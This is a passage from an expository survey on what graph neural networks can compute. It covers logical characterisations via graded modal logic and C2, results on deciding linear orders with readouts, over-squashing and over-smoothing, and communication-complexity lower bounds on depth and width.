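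In 2024 Adam-Day and other colleagues extended the result from yes-or-no answers to numerical outputs such as class probabilities, which converge to a constant as the graph grows. Their result covers networks that use means or attention, including graph transformers, and it applies to several other kinds of random graph, some of them sparse. In sparse graphs a node may have only a few neighbours, so the node vectors stay different. But the proportions of the various neighbourhoods converge as the graph grows, so the output of a mean readout does too.

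All these results concern graphs drawn from a single distribution. If the two classes come from different distributions, for instance with 30% and 60% red nodes, each has its own limit. A network that separates the two limits becomes more accurate as the graphs grow.

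## Which logical properties a network can decide

Many yes-or-no questions about a node correspond to formulas of first-order logic. The variables in such a formula stand for nodes. Its basic statements are that a node has a certain colour, that an edge joins two nodes, or that two variables stand for the same node. "Not", "and", "or" and the quantifiers "there is a node" ($\exists$) and "for every node" ($\forall$) combine these statements. For example, a node $x$ has at least two red neighbours if

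$$\exists y\,\exists z\,\big(y \neq z \wedge E(x,y) \wedge E(x,z) \wedge \mathrm{Red}(y) \wedge \mathrm{Red}(z)\big).$$

A formula with no free variables describes the whole graph. For instance, $\exists x\,\exists y\,\exists z\,(E(x,y) \wedge E(y,z) \wedge E(x,z))$ is true of exactly the graphs that contain a triangle. No first-order formula is true of exactly the connected graphs, or of exactly the graphs with an even number of nodes.

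In this section, a fixed network decides a property of nodes if it gives the right answer at every node of every graph, whatever the graph's size. Each node has a colour from a finite list, and its starting vector encodes that colour.

Two fragments of first-order logic matter here. Graded modal logic starts from the colours and allows "not", "and", and the quantifier

$$\exists^{\ge N} y\,\big(E(x,y) \wedge \varphi(y)\big),$$

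which means that at least $N$ neighbours of $x$ have the property $\varphi$. The property $\varphi$ may contain further quantifiers of the same kind. Grohe gives the example of a node with at most one neighbour that itself has more than ten neighbours of a certain colour. A formula of this logic can reach distant nodes only by moving from neighbour to neighbour.

The larger fragment is the two-variable counting logic C2, which can also refer to nodes that are not neighbours, as in

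$$\mathrm{Red}(x) \wedge \exists y\,\big(\neg E(x,y) \wedge \exists^{\ge 2} x\,(E(y,x) \wedge \mathrm{Blue}(x))\big).$$

The formula is true if $x$ is red and some node that is not a neighbour of $x$ has at least two blue neighbours. It uses the variable $x$ twice, for different nodes. C2 cannot express that a graph contains a triangle, because the third corner has to be compared with two other nodes at once.

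C2 separates the same graphs as colour refinement, but this does not imply that a fixed network decides exactly the C2 properties. A network can separate every pair of graphs that a property separates and still not decide the property with one set of weights.

### Networks without a readout

Barceló, Kostylev and colleagues (2020) showed in *The Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* that networks in which messages travel only along edges can decide a first-order property of nodes if and only if graded modal logic can express it.

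The simple C2 property "$x$ is red and the graph contains a green node" is outside this class. Suppose a network with $L$ layers decides it. On a line of $L+2$ red nodes, the network must output no at the first node. Recolouring the last node green changes the correct output to yes, but that node is $L+1$ steps away, so the first node's vector does not change and the network still outputs no. Adding layers does not help, because the green node may be in a part of the graph not connected to $x$.

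To show that a network can decide every formula of graded modal logic, Barceló and colleagues give each subformula its own entry in the node vectors. The entry should become 1 at the nodes where the subformula is true and 0 elsewhere. Every layer applies the same weights and then the function $\sigma(z) = \min(\max(0,z),1)$, which clips its input to between 0 and 1. The rules are:

- for a colour, keep the entry as it is;
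- for "not $\varphi$", compute $\sigma(1 - h_\varphi)$;
- for "$\varphi$ and $\psi$", compute $\sigma(h_\varphi + h_\psi - 1)$;
- for "at least $N$ neighbours have $\varphi$", compute $\sigma\big(\sum_{u \in N(v)} h_\varphi(u) - N + 1\big)$.

The last rule works for any number of neighbours. If $m$ of them have the property, the sum is $m$, and $\sigma(m - N + 1)$ is 1 when $m \ge N$ and 0 otherwise.

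For example, take the property "$x$ is red and has at least two neighbours that have no blue neighbour". The test graph has a red node $r$ with three white neighbours $p$, $q$ and $s$, and a blue node $t$ whose only neighbour is $s$.

| Entry | Rule | Correct after layer | $r$ | $p$ | $q$ | $s$ | $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Red | keep | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Blue | keep | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
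| 3. Has a blue neighbour | $\sigma(\sum h_2)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4. Has no blue neighbour | $\sigma(1 - h_3)$ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5. At least two neighbours with entry 4 | $\sigma(\sum h_4 - 1)$ | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6. Entry 1 and entry 5 | $\sigma(h_1 + h_5 - 1)$ | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After four layers, entry 6 is 1 at $r$ only, which is correct. Entries can be wrong after earlier layers. After the first layer, entry 4 is 1 at every node, including $s$, because the layer computed it from entry 3, which was still 0 everywhere. The second layer corrects entry 4, which stays correct afterward.

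The network's state vector at each vertex has one entry per subformula, and the network does not grow with the graph, unlike the networks that imitate colour refinement on graphs of a given size. Two ReLU units can replace the clipping function, since $\sigma(z) = \max(0,z) - \max(0,z-1)$. According to Grohe, the proof does not carry over easily to smooth functions such as the sigmoid, because the sums can be arbitrarily large and the theorem that feed-forward networks can approximate any continuous function applies only on a bounded range.

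The other half of the theorem holds for any message, aggregation and update functions. Its proof uses Martin Otto's 2019 result that if graded modal logic cannot express a first-order property, then there are a node with the property and a node without it, possibly in different graphs, that have the same colour in every round of colour refinement. Any message-passing network therefore gives both nodes the same answer and is wrong at one of them. For the property "lies on a triangle", a node of a triangle and a node of a hexagon are such a pair.

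The theorem covers only first-order properties, but networks can also decide others. For example, a sum or mean layer can decide whether a node has more red than blue neighbours, which first-order logic cannot express. In 2024, Michael Benedikt and colleagues found a logic that expresses exactly the properties, first-order or not, that networks with sums and bounded activation functions can decide. Its quantifiers, named after the logician Mojżesz Presburger, can compare counts such as the numbers of red and blue neighbours.

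### Adding a readout to every layer

Barceló and colleagues then added a global sum over all nodes to each layer and proved that such networks can decide every C2 property.

The proof depends on having only two variables. When a C2 formula quantifies over $y$, the only other node it can refer to is $x$, and $y$ is either $x$ itself, a neighbour of $x$, or neither. Every C2 formula therefore has an equivalent form in which each quantifier counts the nodes $y$ in one or more of these three groups that have some property depending only on $y$. The network can already count neighbours, and it finds the number of other nodes by subtracting from the total.

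In the earlier example, let $B$ be the property of having at least two blue neighbours. One layer computes $B$ at every node. The next layer sums $B$ over the whole graph and subtracts the sum over the neighbours of $x$. If five nodes have $B$ and three of them are neighbours of $x$, two non-neighbours have it, so the quantified part of the formula is true. In general, the rule for "at least $N$ non-neighbours have $\varphi$" is

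$$\sigma\Big(\sum_{u \in V} h_\varphi(u) - \sum_{u \in N(v)} h_\varphi(u) - N + 1\Big).$$

A single readout after the last local layer is also enough, but the construction is much less practical. The local layers encode each node's colour, which stands for its tree of neighbours, neighbours' neighbours and so on, as one whole number. In each round, a node with the number $c$ gets the new number $2^c$ times one odd prime for each neighbour: 3 for a neighbour with the number 0, 5 for 1, 7 for 2, and so on. For example, a node with the number 1 and neighbours 0, 0 and 2 gets $2 \cdot 3 \cdot 3 \cdot 7 = 126$, and factoring 126 recovers all four numbers. The readout then collects the numbers of all nodes, and the final update decodes them and evaluates the formula. The numbers grow very quickly. If all nodes start with 0, a node with 20 neighbours has the number $3^{20}$ after one round, and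 in the next round it contributes roughly the 3.5-billionth prime to each neighbour's product.

### A property outside C2

Barceló and colleagues left open whether networks with a readout in every layer can decide some first-order properties that C2 cannot express. These networks cannot decide all such properties, because they cannot distinguish the hexagon from the two triangles. Five years later, Hauke and Wałęga (2026) found a first-order property that these networks can decide and C2 cannot express, in *Aggregate-Combine-Readout GNNs Can Express Logical Classifiers Beyond the Logic C2*.

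Their first example uses directed graphs, in which each edge has a direction and a node aggregates its incoming and outgoing edges separately. The property is that the edges form a strict linear order, meaning that the nodes can stand in a row so that each has an edge to every later node and to no earlier one. Three first-order conditions define it:

1. No node has an edge to itself.
2. Between any two different nodes there is an edge in at least one direction.
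3. If there are edges from $x$ to $y$ and from $y$ to $z$, there is also one from $x$ to $z$.

The third condition uses three variables, and a network cannot check it directly. Hauke and Wałęga's network instead checks that all nodes have different in-degrees (numbers of incoming edges). In a linear order on $n$ nodes, the in-degrees are $0, 1, \dots, n-1$. Conversely, if conditions 1 and 2 hold and all in-degrees are different, they are again $0, 1, \dots, n-1$. By condition 2, the node with in-degree 0 has edges to all the others. The node with in-degree 1 receives its only edge from that first node, so it has edges to all the remaining nodes. Continuing in this way puts the nodes in order.

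Their network has three layers. The first gives a node with in-degree $k$ the code $10^k$. The second adds up the codes of the nodes from which it receives edges. For four nodes in order, this gives:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-degree | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Code after layer 1 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1000 |
| Sum of incoming codes after layer 2 | 0 | 1 | 11 | 111 |

The third layer is a readout that checks that all codes are different and that each node with the code $10^k$ has a sum whose decimal digits are $k$ ones. If both conditions hold, the node with in-degree $k$ receives edges from exactly the nodes with in-degrees $0$ to $k-1$, so the graph is a linear order. The readout passes the result to every node.

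Checking only that the in-degrees differ would not be enough. In the graph with edges $a \to c$, $b \to c$ and $c \to b$, the in-degrees of $a$, $b$ and $c$ are 0, 1 and 2, but no edge joins $a$ and $b$. The second check detects this, because $b$ has in-degree 1 but its sum is 100 instead of 1.

It remains to show that no C2 formula expresses the property. Given a C2 formula, let $\ell$ be its number of nested quantifiers and $c$ the largest number in its "at least" quantifiers. Let $n = \ell c + 1$ and take a linear order on the $2n+1$ nodes $v_{-n}, \dots, v_n$. Reversing the edge from $v_{-1}$ to $v_1$ in a copy of this graph creates the cycle $v_{-1} \to v_0 \to v_1 \to v_{-1}$, so the copy is not a linear order. Hauke and Wałęga prove that the formula cannot distinguish the two graphs.

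The proof uses a version of colour refinement that counts each colour only up to $c$ and also records the colours of non-neighbours. After $\ell$ rounds, it separates exactly the nodes that C2 formulas with these limits can separate. Round 1 can single out only the $c$ nodes at each end of the order. All the others have at least $c$ incoming and $c$ outgoing edges, so they get the same colour. Each further round singles out at most $c$ more nodes at each end. The order is long enough that $v_{-1}$ and $v_1$ share the common colour throughout, and before each round both have at least $c$ nodes of that colour on either side. Reversing the edge between them therefore changes only counts that are already at the cap. With $\ell = 2$ and $c = 2$, for example, the order has 11 nodes.

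First-order logic can define a linear order using three variables, and the network can recognise one because it can count without an upper limit. A single C2 formula has only two variables and can count only up to a fixed number. For any given $n$, a C2 formula can require exactly one node of each in-degree from $0$ to $n-1$, but the formula gets longer as $n$ grows. An infinitely long C2 formula could cover all sizes at once. Hauke and Wałęga thus also proved a purely logical result, that C2 with infinitely long formulas can express more first-order properties than ordinary C2 can.

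### Counting walks with sums alone

The network with powers of ten uses functions that a feed-forward network cannot compute exactly over an unlimited range, and its readout compares all pairs of nodes. C2 could therefore still have been the exact limit for networks built from standard parts. Funk and Kojelis (2026) ruled this out in *Towards Understanding the Expressive Power of GNNs with Global Readout*, using a network with only sums, linear maps and ReLU units, followed by a threshold.

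Their network rests on a new description of linear orders. A directed graph with $n$ nodes is a strict linear order exactly when it has

$$\binom{n}{2} = \frac{n(n-1)}{2} \text{ edges} \quad\text{and}\quad \binom{n}{3} = \frac{n(n-1)(n-2)}{6}$$

homomorphisms from the directed path of two edges. These homomorphisms are the walks $u \to v \to w$ that follow two edges in a row.

The linear order on three nodes with edges $a \to b$, $b \to c$ and $a \to c$ has one walk of length two, $a \to b \to c$. Reversing the edge between $a$ and $c$ gives a cycle, which also has three edges but has three walks of length two, one starting at each node. The graph with edges $a \to c$, $b \to c$ and $c \to b$ also has three such walks: $a \to c \to b$, $b \to c \to b$ and $c \to b \to c$.

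If every pair of nodes has exactly one edge between them, any three nodes form either an order, which contains one walk, or a cycle, which contains three. The total number of walks is therefore $\binom{n}{3}$ plus twice the number of cycles of length three, and it equals $\binom{n}{3}$ only if there are no such cycles. In that case condition 3 holds and the graph is a linear order.

Graphs with self-loops or with edges in both directions between two nodes need a longer argument. The number of walks through a node is its in-degree times its out-degree. For given lists of in-degrees and out-degrees, the total is smallest when the nodes with the largest in-degrees have the smallest out-degrees. The Gale–Ryser theorem determines which row and column sums a table of zeros and ones can have, and so limits which in-degrees are possible for given out-degrees. Together, these facts give a lower bound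 on the number of walks that depends only on the out-degrees. If the out-degrees are not $n-1, n-2, \dots, 0$, moving one unit from an out-degree that is too large to one that is too small lowers the bound, so only the degrees of a linear order reach the minimum, $\binom{n}{3}$.

Sums can compute all four numbers. Every node starts with the value 1.

1. Summing over outgoing edges gives each node its out-degree, and a readout adds these up to the number of edges.
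2. Summing the out-degrees over outgoing edges gives the number of walks from each node, and a readout adds these up.
3. One readout gives every node $n$, a second gives $n^2$ and a third gives $n^3$. The two targets are $(n^2 - n)/2$ and $(n^3 - 3n^2 + 2n)/6$.

The network then compares each count with its target by adding $\max(0, a - b)$ and $\max(0, b - a)$. It outputs yes if the total is 0. For the three-node cycle, the total is 2. The whole network has six layers.

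The theorem assumes exact arithmetic. In 32-bit floating point, every whole number is exact only up to $2^{24} = 256^3$, so $n^3$ already needs rounding at 257 nodes.

### Undirected graphs

Barceló and colleagues asked their question about undirected graphs, whose edges cannot form a linear order. Both later papers therefore encode directed graphs as coloured undirected ones. Hauke and Wałęga replace each directed edge with a path of three undirected edges through two new nodes. The original nodes get one colour, the new node nearer the start of the edge a second, and the new node nearer the end a third, so the colours preserve the direction. The property is now that the graph encodes a linear order in this way.

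A network with five layers decides this property. The first layer gives each original node a code, which is a power of ten determined by its number of outgoing encoded edges. The next three layers pass these codes backwards along the paths, so that each original node collects the codes of the nodes it has edges to. The fifth layer checks the result with a readout. The argument that C2 cannot express the property also applies here.

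With this encoding, a graph could contain several encoded edges between the same two nodes, which would make the count of walks wrong, so Funk and Kojelis used another. They split each node $v$ into a source $s_v$ and a sink $t_v$, joined through a third node, and replaced each directed edge from $u$ to $v$ with an undirected edge between $s_u$ and $t_v$. The walk $u \to v \to w$ then runs from $s_u$ to $t_v$, through the connecting node to $s_v$, and on to $t_w$. The colours let the network follow exactly these routes.

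### When the match with logic returns

Both networks for linear orders count neighbours without limit and then use a readout to compare the results. Funk and Kojelis proved that, in two settings, restricting how networks count neighbours restores an exact match with logic.

In the first setting, the network runs only on graphs where each node has at most $c$ neighbours, for some fixed $c$, but the graphs may have any number of nodes. In the second, the graphs are arbitrary but the aggregation is bounded, meaning that it ignores copies of a message beyond the first $c$. Maximum aggregation is bounded with $c = 1$, but sum and mean are not bounded. The readout may be any function in both settings.

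In each setting, the first-order properties that networks can decide are exactly those expressible in graded modal logic extended with the quantifier "at least $k$ nodes in the whole graph have $\varphi$". This logic is weaker than C2 on graphs in general, because it cannot express properties of non-neighbours such as the one in the earlier example. When degrees are bounded, the two logics express the same properties. For example, if no node has more than four neighbours, "some non-neighbour of $x$ has $B$" means that, for some $j$ from 0 to 4, exactly $j$ neighbours of $x$ have $B$ and at least $j+1$ nodes of the whole graph do. Molecules and road networks have small degrees, so C2 describes the first-order properties that networks can decide on them.

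The proof shows why an unrestricted readout does not let the network decide any more first-order properties. Suppose the network has $L$ layers and a bounded aggregation, and call two nodes alike if $L-1$ rounds of refinement with counts capped at $c$ give them the same colour. If $w$ and $w'$ are alike, and $v$ has an edge to $w$ but not to $w'$, then replacing the edge to $w$ with one to $w'$ changes none of the network's answers. Adding an edge from $v$ to a node that is like $c$ of its existing neighbours doesn't change them either.

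Funk and Kojelis use such changes to turn any graph into a very regular one on which the network gives the same answers. On these regular graphs, a first-order formula can count the nodes of each kind only up to a fixed number. The property therefore depends only on these capped counts and on the kind of node that $x$ is, and the extended graded modal logic can express both. The readout can count further, for example to check whether the number of nodes is even, but first-order logic cannot express that property.

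Without these restrictions, no known logic matches networks with sums and a readout in every layer. The first-order properties they decide include all of C2 and the encoded linear orders, but not the existence of a triangle. In a later summary, *Towards Understanding the Expressive Power of GNNs with Global Readout (Extended Summary)*, Funk and Kojelis suggest starting the search for a matching logic from FO+C. FO+C extends first-order logic with formulas that can calculate with counts, and Grohe has used it to bound what such networks compute. Funk and Kojelis also leave open the case of unbounded sums over neighbours with a bounded readout. More is known about some other types of network. Mean aggregation has its own logics, and *Logical Characterizations of Recurrent Graph Neural Networks with Reals and Floats*, by Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues, gives exact logics for recurrent networks.

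### Learning a property from examples

These theorems show whether suitable weights exist, but not whether training finds them. Barceló and colleagues tested this with the property "$x$ is red and the graph contains a blue node". They trained on 5,000 graphs with 50 to 100 nodes, then tested on similar graphs and on larger ones. About 20% of the nodes had the property, so a network that always predicted no would classify about 80% of them correctly. The table gives the percentage of nodes that each network classified correctly.

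| Network | Lines, training | Lines, larger graphs | Random graphs, training | Random graphs, larger graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven layers, no readout | 89.2 | 89.7 | 96.7 | 95.8 |
| GIN, seven layers | 86.3 | 87.0 | 81.8 | 81.3 |
| One layer with readout | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The network without a readout scored much higher on random graphs than on lines, although by the theorem it cannot decide the property on either. Distances in random graphs are short, so seven layers are often enough to reach a blue node if there is one.

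A second experiment used three properties that C2 can express with nested quantifiers. A node $x$ has the first property if the number of its blue non-neighbours lies in a certain range. It has the second if the number of its non-neighbours with the first property lies in a certain range, and the third is defined from the second in the same way. About half of the nodes had each property.

| Network | First property, training / larger | Second, training / larger | Third, training / larger |
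|---|---|---|---|
| No readout | 83.9 / 67.1 | 69.4 / 66.7 | 65.7 / 63.2 |
| One layer with readout | 100 / 100 | 82.7 / 72.6 | 76.0 / 77.3 |
| Three layers with readout | 100 / 100 | 90.3 / 83.6 | 81.7 / 74.8 |

Three layers with a readout can represent the third property exactly, because each layer can count the non-neighbours that have the previous property and check that the count is within the range. Trained networks reached only 81.7% accuracy on their training examples because training did not find weights that do this. Accuracy was even lower on larger graphs.

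Barceló and colleagues also compared the two designs on PPI, a benchmark for predicting the functions of proteins in interaction networks. The network with a readout can decide more properties, but it scored lower on the F1 measure, which combines precision and recall: 95.4, against 97.5 for the network without one.

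## Depth, width and information from far away

The theorems that match message-passing networks with colour refinement allow any number of layers and vectors of any length. Practical networks have a few layers and tens or hundreds of numbers per node, and they can fail on graphs that colour refinement separates easily. *What Expressivity Theory Misses* (Kemper, Wollschläger and Günnemann, 2025) gives an extreme case, in which every node of a graph has a different label. One round of colour refinement then separates all non-isomorphic graphs, so colour refinement rules out no task. Trained networks still do badly on some tasks because they lose information as it passes between nodes.

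### Under-reaching

If the answer depends on a node more steps away than the network has layers, the network fails however wide it is. This is called under-reaching, and it is why networks without a readout cannot detect a distant green node. In *On the Bottleneck of Graph Neural Networks and its Practical Implications*, Alon and Yahav (2020) define a task's problem radius as how far information must travel to solve it.

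Under-reaching is possible only when a network has fewer layers than the diameter of the graph. The molecules in QM9 have an average diameter of 6.35 and a maximum of 10, so ten layers are enough for information from each atom to reach every other.

### A bottleneck in a tree

Each added layer lets a node receive information from one step farther away, and the number of nodes within reach often grows exponentially with the number of layers. In a binary tree, the root has 2 nodes at distance 1, 4 at distance 2 and $2^r$ at distance $r$, but the length of its vector stays fixed. Alon and Yahav named the resulting loss of information over-squashing.

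They designed a task to measure it. Each of the $2^r$ leaves of a binary tree has a different letter and a different number of blue neighbours, and all edges point towards the root. The network must output the letter of the leaf that has as many blue neighbours as the root. The pairing of letters and numbers changes from graph to graph, so the network cannot memorise it.

GCN and GIN add up the messages from the root's two children. Since the root's number could match any leaf, this sum has to distinguish all $(2^r)!$ possible pairings of letters and numbers.

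| Depth $r$ | Leaves | Bits needed | 32-bit numbers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 16 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 45 | 2 |
| 5 | 32 | 118 | 4 |
| 6 | 64 | 296 | 10 |
| 7 | 128 | 717 | 23 |
| 8 | 256 | 1,684 | 53 |

Alon and Yahav's count is slightly lower because they treat pairings that differ only by swapping siblings as the same. By either count, a vector of 32 numbers could be enough up to depth 7 but not at depth 8.

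Trained networks failed much earlier. With vectors of 32 numbers, GCN got only 70% of its training examples right at depth 4. GAT and GGNN, a network with learned gates, still fitted the training data perfectly at that depth, but none of the four network types did at depth 5. Alon and Yahav explain the difference at depth 4 by the last layer, where attention can ignore the child that does not lead to the right leaf, so the vector needs to hold information from only half of the leaves.

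The counting argument does not explain the failure at depth 4, where two numbers per node would suffice and the network had 32. Even with 512 numbers per node, the networks fitted the task only up to depth 7. A compact code for the pairing exists, but gradient descent did not find it. Alon and Yahav acknowledge this possibility.

*On the Bottleneck of Graph Neural Networks and its Practical Implications* also looks for over-squashing in practice. Joining all pairs of nodes in only the last layer of tuned networks for QM9 reduced the error by 42% on average over six types of network. Doubling the length of the vectors reduced it by 5.5%. Using ten layers did not help, so the cause was not under-reaching, where a network has too few layers for distant information to arrive. The original edges still mattered, because joining all pairs in every layer made the error 1,500% higher.

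The experiment does not isolate over-squashing, however. For one of the networks, a version of GIN, the error on the zero-point vibrational energy fell from 12.93 to 5.03, while the error on the dipole moment fell only from 2.64 to 2.54. The vibrational energy grows with the size of the molecule, and a layer that sums over all atoms may make such quantities easier to learn even if the bonds are not a bottleneck.

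### How much a distant node can change a vector

Di Giovanni, Giusti and colleagues (2023), in *On Over-Squashing in Message Passing Neural Networks*, measure over-squashing with a derivative. If changing the input of node $u$ barely changes the final vector of node $v$, then little information from $u$ has arrived. For layers that take a weighted sum over neighbours, multiply by a matrix and apply a nonlinear function, they prove that after $m$ layers

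$$\left\| \frac{\partial h_v^{(m)}}{\partial h_u^{(0)}} \right\| \;\le\; \underbrace{(c\,w\,p)^m}_{\text{network}} \;\underbrace{(S^m)_{vu}}_{\text{graph}}.$$

Here $p$ is the width, $w$ the largest entry in any weight matrix, and $c$ the steepest slope of the nonlinear function, which is 1 for ReLU. The matrix $S$ holds the weights that nodes give to messages from their neighbours and from themselves. To get the entry $(S^m)_{vu}$, multiply the weights along each walk of $m$ steps between $u$ and $v$, then add up the products.

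On a ring, a GCN without self-loops gives each neighbour the weight 1/2. Two walks of $r$ steps connect opposite nodes at distance $r$, so the graph factor is $2 \cdot 2^{-r} = 2^{-(r-1)}$. At distance 10, the factor is about 0.002 on a ring, 0.026 on a ring with additional edges across it, and 0.00014 on a clique with a path attached.

In the matching experiment, one node carried a label and a node at distance $r$ had to output it, using $r$ layers. GCN, GIN, GraphSAGE and GAT all had the most trouble with the clique and path, then the ring, then the ring with extra edges, as the graph factors predict. This difficulty differs from the one in the tree, where a vector has to hold many labels at once, because here only one label has to cross the graph.

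Greater width, meaning longer vectors, also raises the network factor in the bound, and in the experiments a wider GCN solved the task at greater distances. Di Giovanni and colleagues warn that the added width makes the network more sensitive to all its inputs, not only the distant ones, and may lead to overfitting.

The bound is informative only when it is small enough to prove that a node has little influence. With $p = 64$ and $w = 0.1$, the network factor multiplies the bound by 6.4 per layer and the ring only halves it, so the bound grows with distance and rules nothing out. Di Giovanni and colleagues point out that nearby nodes still have far more influence than distant ones. The formula can therefore rank graphs by difficulty, but it does not predict the distance at which a particular network will fail.

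Using many more layers than the distance requires creates additional walks between the two nodes, but it can make training fail. If a factor computed from the weights and activation slopes is below 1, the gradients of the loss shrink exponentially with depth. A factor of 0.8 per layer leaves about 0.00001 of the gradient after 50 layers. This result does not rule out deep networks whose weights keep the factor close to 1.

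Di Giovanni and colleagues show that, for a simplified ReLU network and on average over its activation patterns, the obstruction between two nodes is roughly proportional to their resistance distance, which also helps to identify cut nodes. Apart from an error that shrinks quickly with depth, adding layers does not change this. Opposite nodes on a ring of 20 have a resistance of 5, while two nodes of a complete graph on 20 nodes have a resistance of 0.1. Adding an edge never increases any resistance, which is why rewiring the graph with extra edges helps information travel between distant nodes. The drawback is a denser graph. If a task depends only on nearby nodes, insensitivity to distant ones is an advantage.

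Other work uses the spectral gap, the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the graph's normalised Laplacian matrix, as an indicator for the whole graph. A gap close to zero means that the graph is nearly split into separate parts. *Short-Range Oversquashing* (2025) notes that this suggests information flows poorly between them.

### Over-smoothing is a different failure

Over-smoothing means that the vectors of all nodes become more alike as layers are added. Repeated averaging causes this. If the nodes of a path hold 6, 0 and 0, and each repeatedly takes the mean of itself and its neighbours, the values become (3, 2, 0), then (2.5, 1.67, 1), then (2.08, 1.72, 1.33). They approach 12/7, about 1.71, at every node.

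Over-squashing limits what a node can learn about distant nodes. It can occur while all node vectors remain very different, for instance if each node keeps its own features but receives nothing from far away. Researchers had long blamed over-smoothing for the poor results of deep networks. Alon and Yahav observed that most of the evidence for this came from tasks that need only two layers, such as sorting papers by subject, and suggested that over-squashing explains the poor results on tasks that need distant information.

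In *Oversmoothing, "Oversquashing", Heterophily, Long-Range, and more*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica (2025) argue that researchers often confuse these problems and state them too generally. They dispute nine common beliefs, including that over-smoothing affects all message-passing networks and that it causes the loss of accuracy.

They stacked layers of several types on Cora, a citation network, and measured the Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared differences between neighbouring vectors:

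$$\sum_{uv \in E} \|h_u - h_v\|^2.$$

GCN's energy collapsed with depth, while GIN's exploded. Doubling the weight matrices made GCN's energy grow instead. When Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica divided the energy by the squared size of all the vectors, the result stayed almost flat for GCN with either set of weights but fell for GAT and GraphSAGE. The collapse in GCN's energy therefore came mostly from its vectors shrinking, not from their becoming relatively more alike. If every layer halves all the vectors, the energy falls by a factor of four per layer, although the relative differences between the vectors are unchanged.

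A collapse does not necessarily harm accuracy. If the nodes of each class converge to a different point, most measures indicate over-smoothing, but a classifier can still separate the classes perfectly. Accuracy can also fall without a collapse. GCNs with and without constant terms both lose accuracy with depth, although the energy collapses in only one of the two. Vanishing gradients and overfitting may also contribute to the loss of accuracy.

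### Lower bounds on depth times width

The bound on derivatives does not establish which tasks are impossible for a graph neural network of a given size. Loukas (2019), in *What graph neural networks cannot learn*, derived such limits from distributed computing, the study of computers that cooperate over a network. In that field's CONGEST model, each node of a graph is a computer with its own identifier and can send at most $b$ bits to each neighbour per round.

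If each node's vector in a message-passing network has $w$ numbers of $O(\log n)$ bits each, a CONGEST algorithm can imitate one layer in one round by sending the whole vector along every edge. A task that needs at least $d$ rounds with $b$-bit messages therefore needs at least $d$ layers in a network of width about $b/\log n$. The table gives some of the resulting conditions, up to constant factors, for $d$ layers of width $w$.

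| Task | Necessary size |
|---|---|
| Detect a cycle of a given odd length, at least 5 | $dw \ge n/\log n$ |
| Detect a cycle of a given even length, at least 4 | $dw \ge \sqrt n/\log n$ |
| Compute the diameter | $dw \ge n/\log n$ |
| Estimate the diameter to within a factor of 3/2 | $dw \ge \sqrt n/\log n$ |
| Check whether a marked subgraph is connected | $d\sqrt w \ge \sqrt n/\log n$ |
| Find a largest set of nodes with no edges between them, at constant width | $d \ge n^2/\log^2 n$ |

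These limits hold although the nodes have unique identifiers and each layer can compute any function, so they do not come from colour refinement or weak update functions. They apply even to short cycles, whose nodes are all within a few steps of each other. To find such a cycle, nodes have to compare lists of identifiers, and in a dense graph these lists are much longer than a message.

The proofs use a result about two people, Alice and Bob, who each hold a string of $q$ bits. To find out whether both have a 1 in the same position, they must exchange on the order of $q$ bits. For cycles of length 10, Alice and Bob each build half of a graph. Each half has two groups of $\sqrt q$ main nodes, and each of the $q$ pairs with one node from each group corresponds to one bit. If the bit is 1, its owner joins the pair by a path of four edges. An edge also joins each of Alice's main nodes to its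 counterpart in Bob's half.

A cycle of length 10 exists exactly when both strings have a 1 in the same position, since the two paths and two connecting edges then have total length $4 + 4 + 2$. A network that detects the cycle would therefore solve Alice and Bob's problem. Only $2\sqrt q$ edges connect the halves, so at most about $2\sqrt q \cdot w \log n$ bits can cross between them in each layer, and the network needs on the order of $\sqrt q/(w \log n)$ layers. The paths give the graph on the order of $q$ nodes, which yields the $\sqrt n/(w \log n)$ bound in the table.

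These are worst-case results for networks without a readout. With an unrestricted readout, one layer is enough if vectors can have as many entries as the largest degree. Each node's vector then holds its neighbours' identifiers, and the readout reconstructs the graph from these vectors.

Loukas tested the idea by training 240 networks, with 5 to 20 layers and widths of 2 to 20, to decide whether a graph contains a cycle of length 4. Each node had the same identifier across all graphs. Some small networks classified every test graph with up to 16 nodes correctly, but on larger graphs none exceeded 95% accuracy, and on the largest, with about 40 nodes, the best stayed below 80%. A network's success depended on the product of its depth and width, and which of the two was larger made little difference.

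Accuracy fell much faster than the theorem requires. Between 16 and 44 nodes, $\sqrt n/\log n$ grows by only about a fifth, and even the largest networks, with a capacity $dw$ of 400, failed. The networks trained on only 1,000 graphs of each size, so difficulty in learning the task probably explains more of the decline than the lower bound does.

### What one exact round of colour refinement costs

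Theorems about colour refinement often equate one network layer with one round of refinement. *Rethinking GNN Expressive Power from a Distributed Computational Model Perspective* (Cui, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses the CONGEST model to show that this equivalence depends on how long the colour labels may be.

They ask for one exact round with short names. Every node starts with a colour from a list whose length is polynomial in $n$, and the network must give each node a new colour from such a list. Two nodes must get the same new colour exactly when they had the same old colour and the same multiset of neighbours' colours. Cui and colleagues prove that in the worst case this takes

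$$d \;\ge\; \text{order of}\quad D + \frac{m}{w \log n}$$

layers, where $D$ is the diameter and $m$ the number of edges, as long as $w$ is much smaller than $n/\log n$. Ignoring constants, a network of width 10 needs about 100 layers for a single round on a graph with 1,000 nodes and 10,000 edges.

In the proof, Alice and Bob want to know whether their strings of $m$ bits are identical. Each builds half a graph, and a single edge joins the halves. Each half contains about $m/n$ collector nodes, and each bit determines which of two differently coloured nodes a collector is joined to. After one exact round, each of Alice's collectors has the same colour as its counterpart in Bob's half if and only if the strings are identical. Testing equality without error requires communicating on the order of $m$ bits, all of which must cross the edge, which carries about $w \log n$ bits per layer. A long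 path between the halves adds the term $D$.

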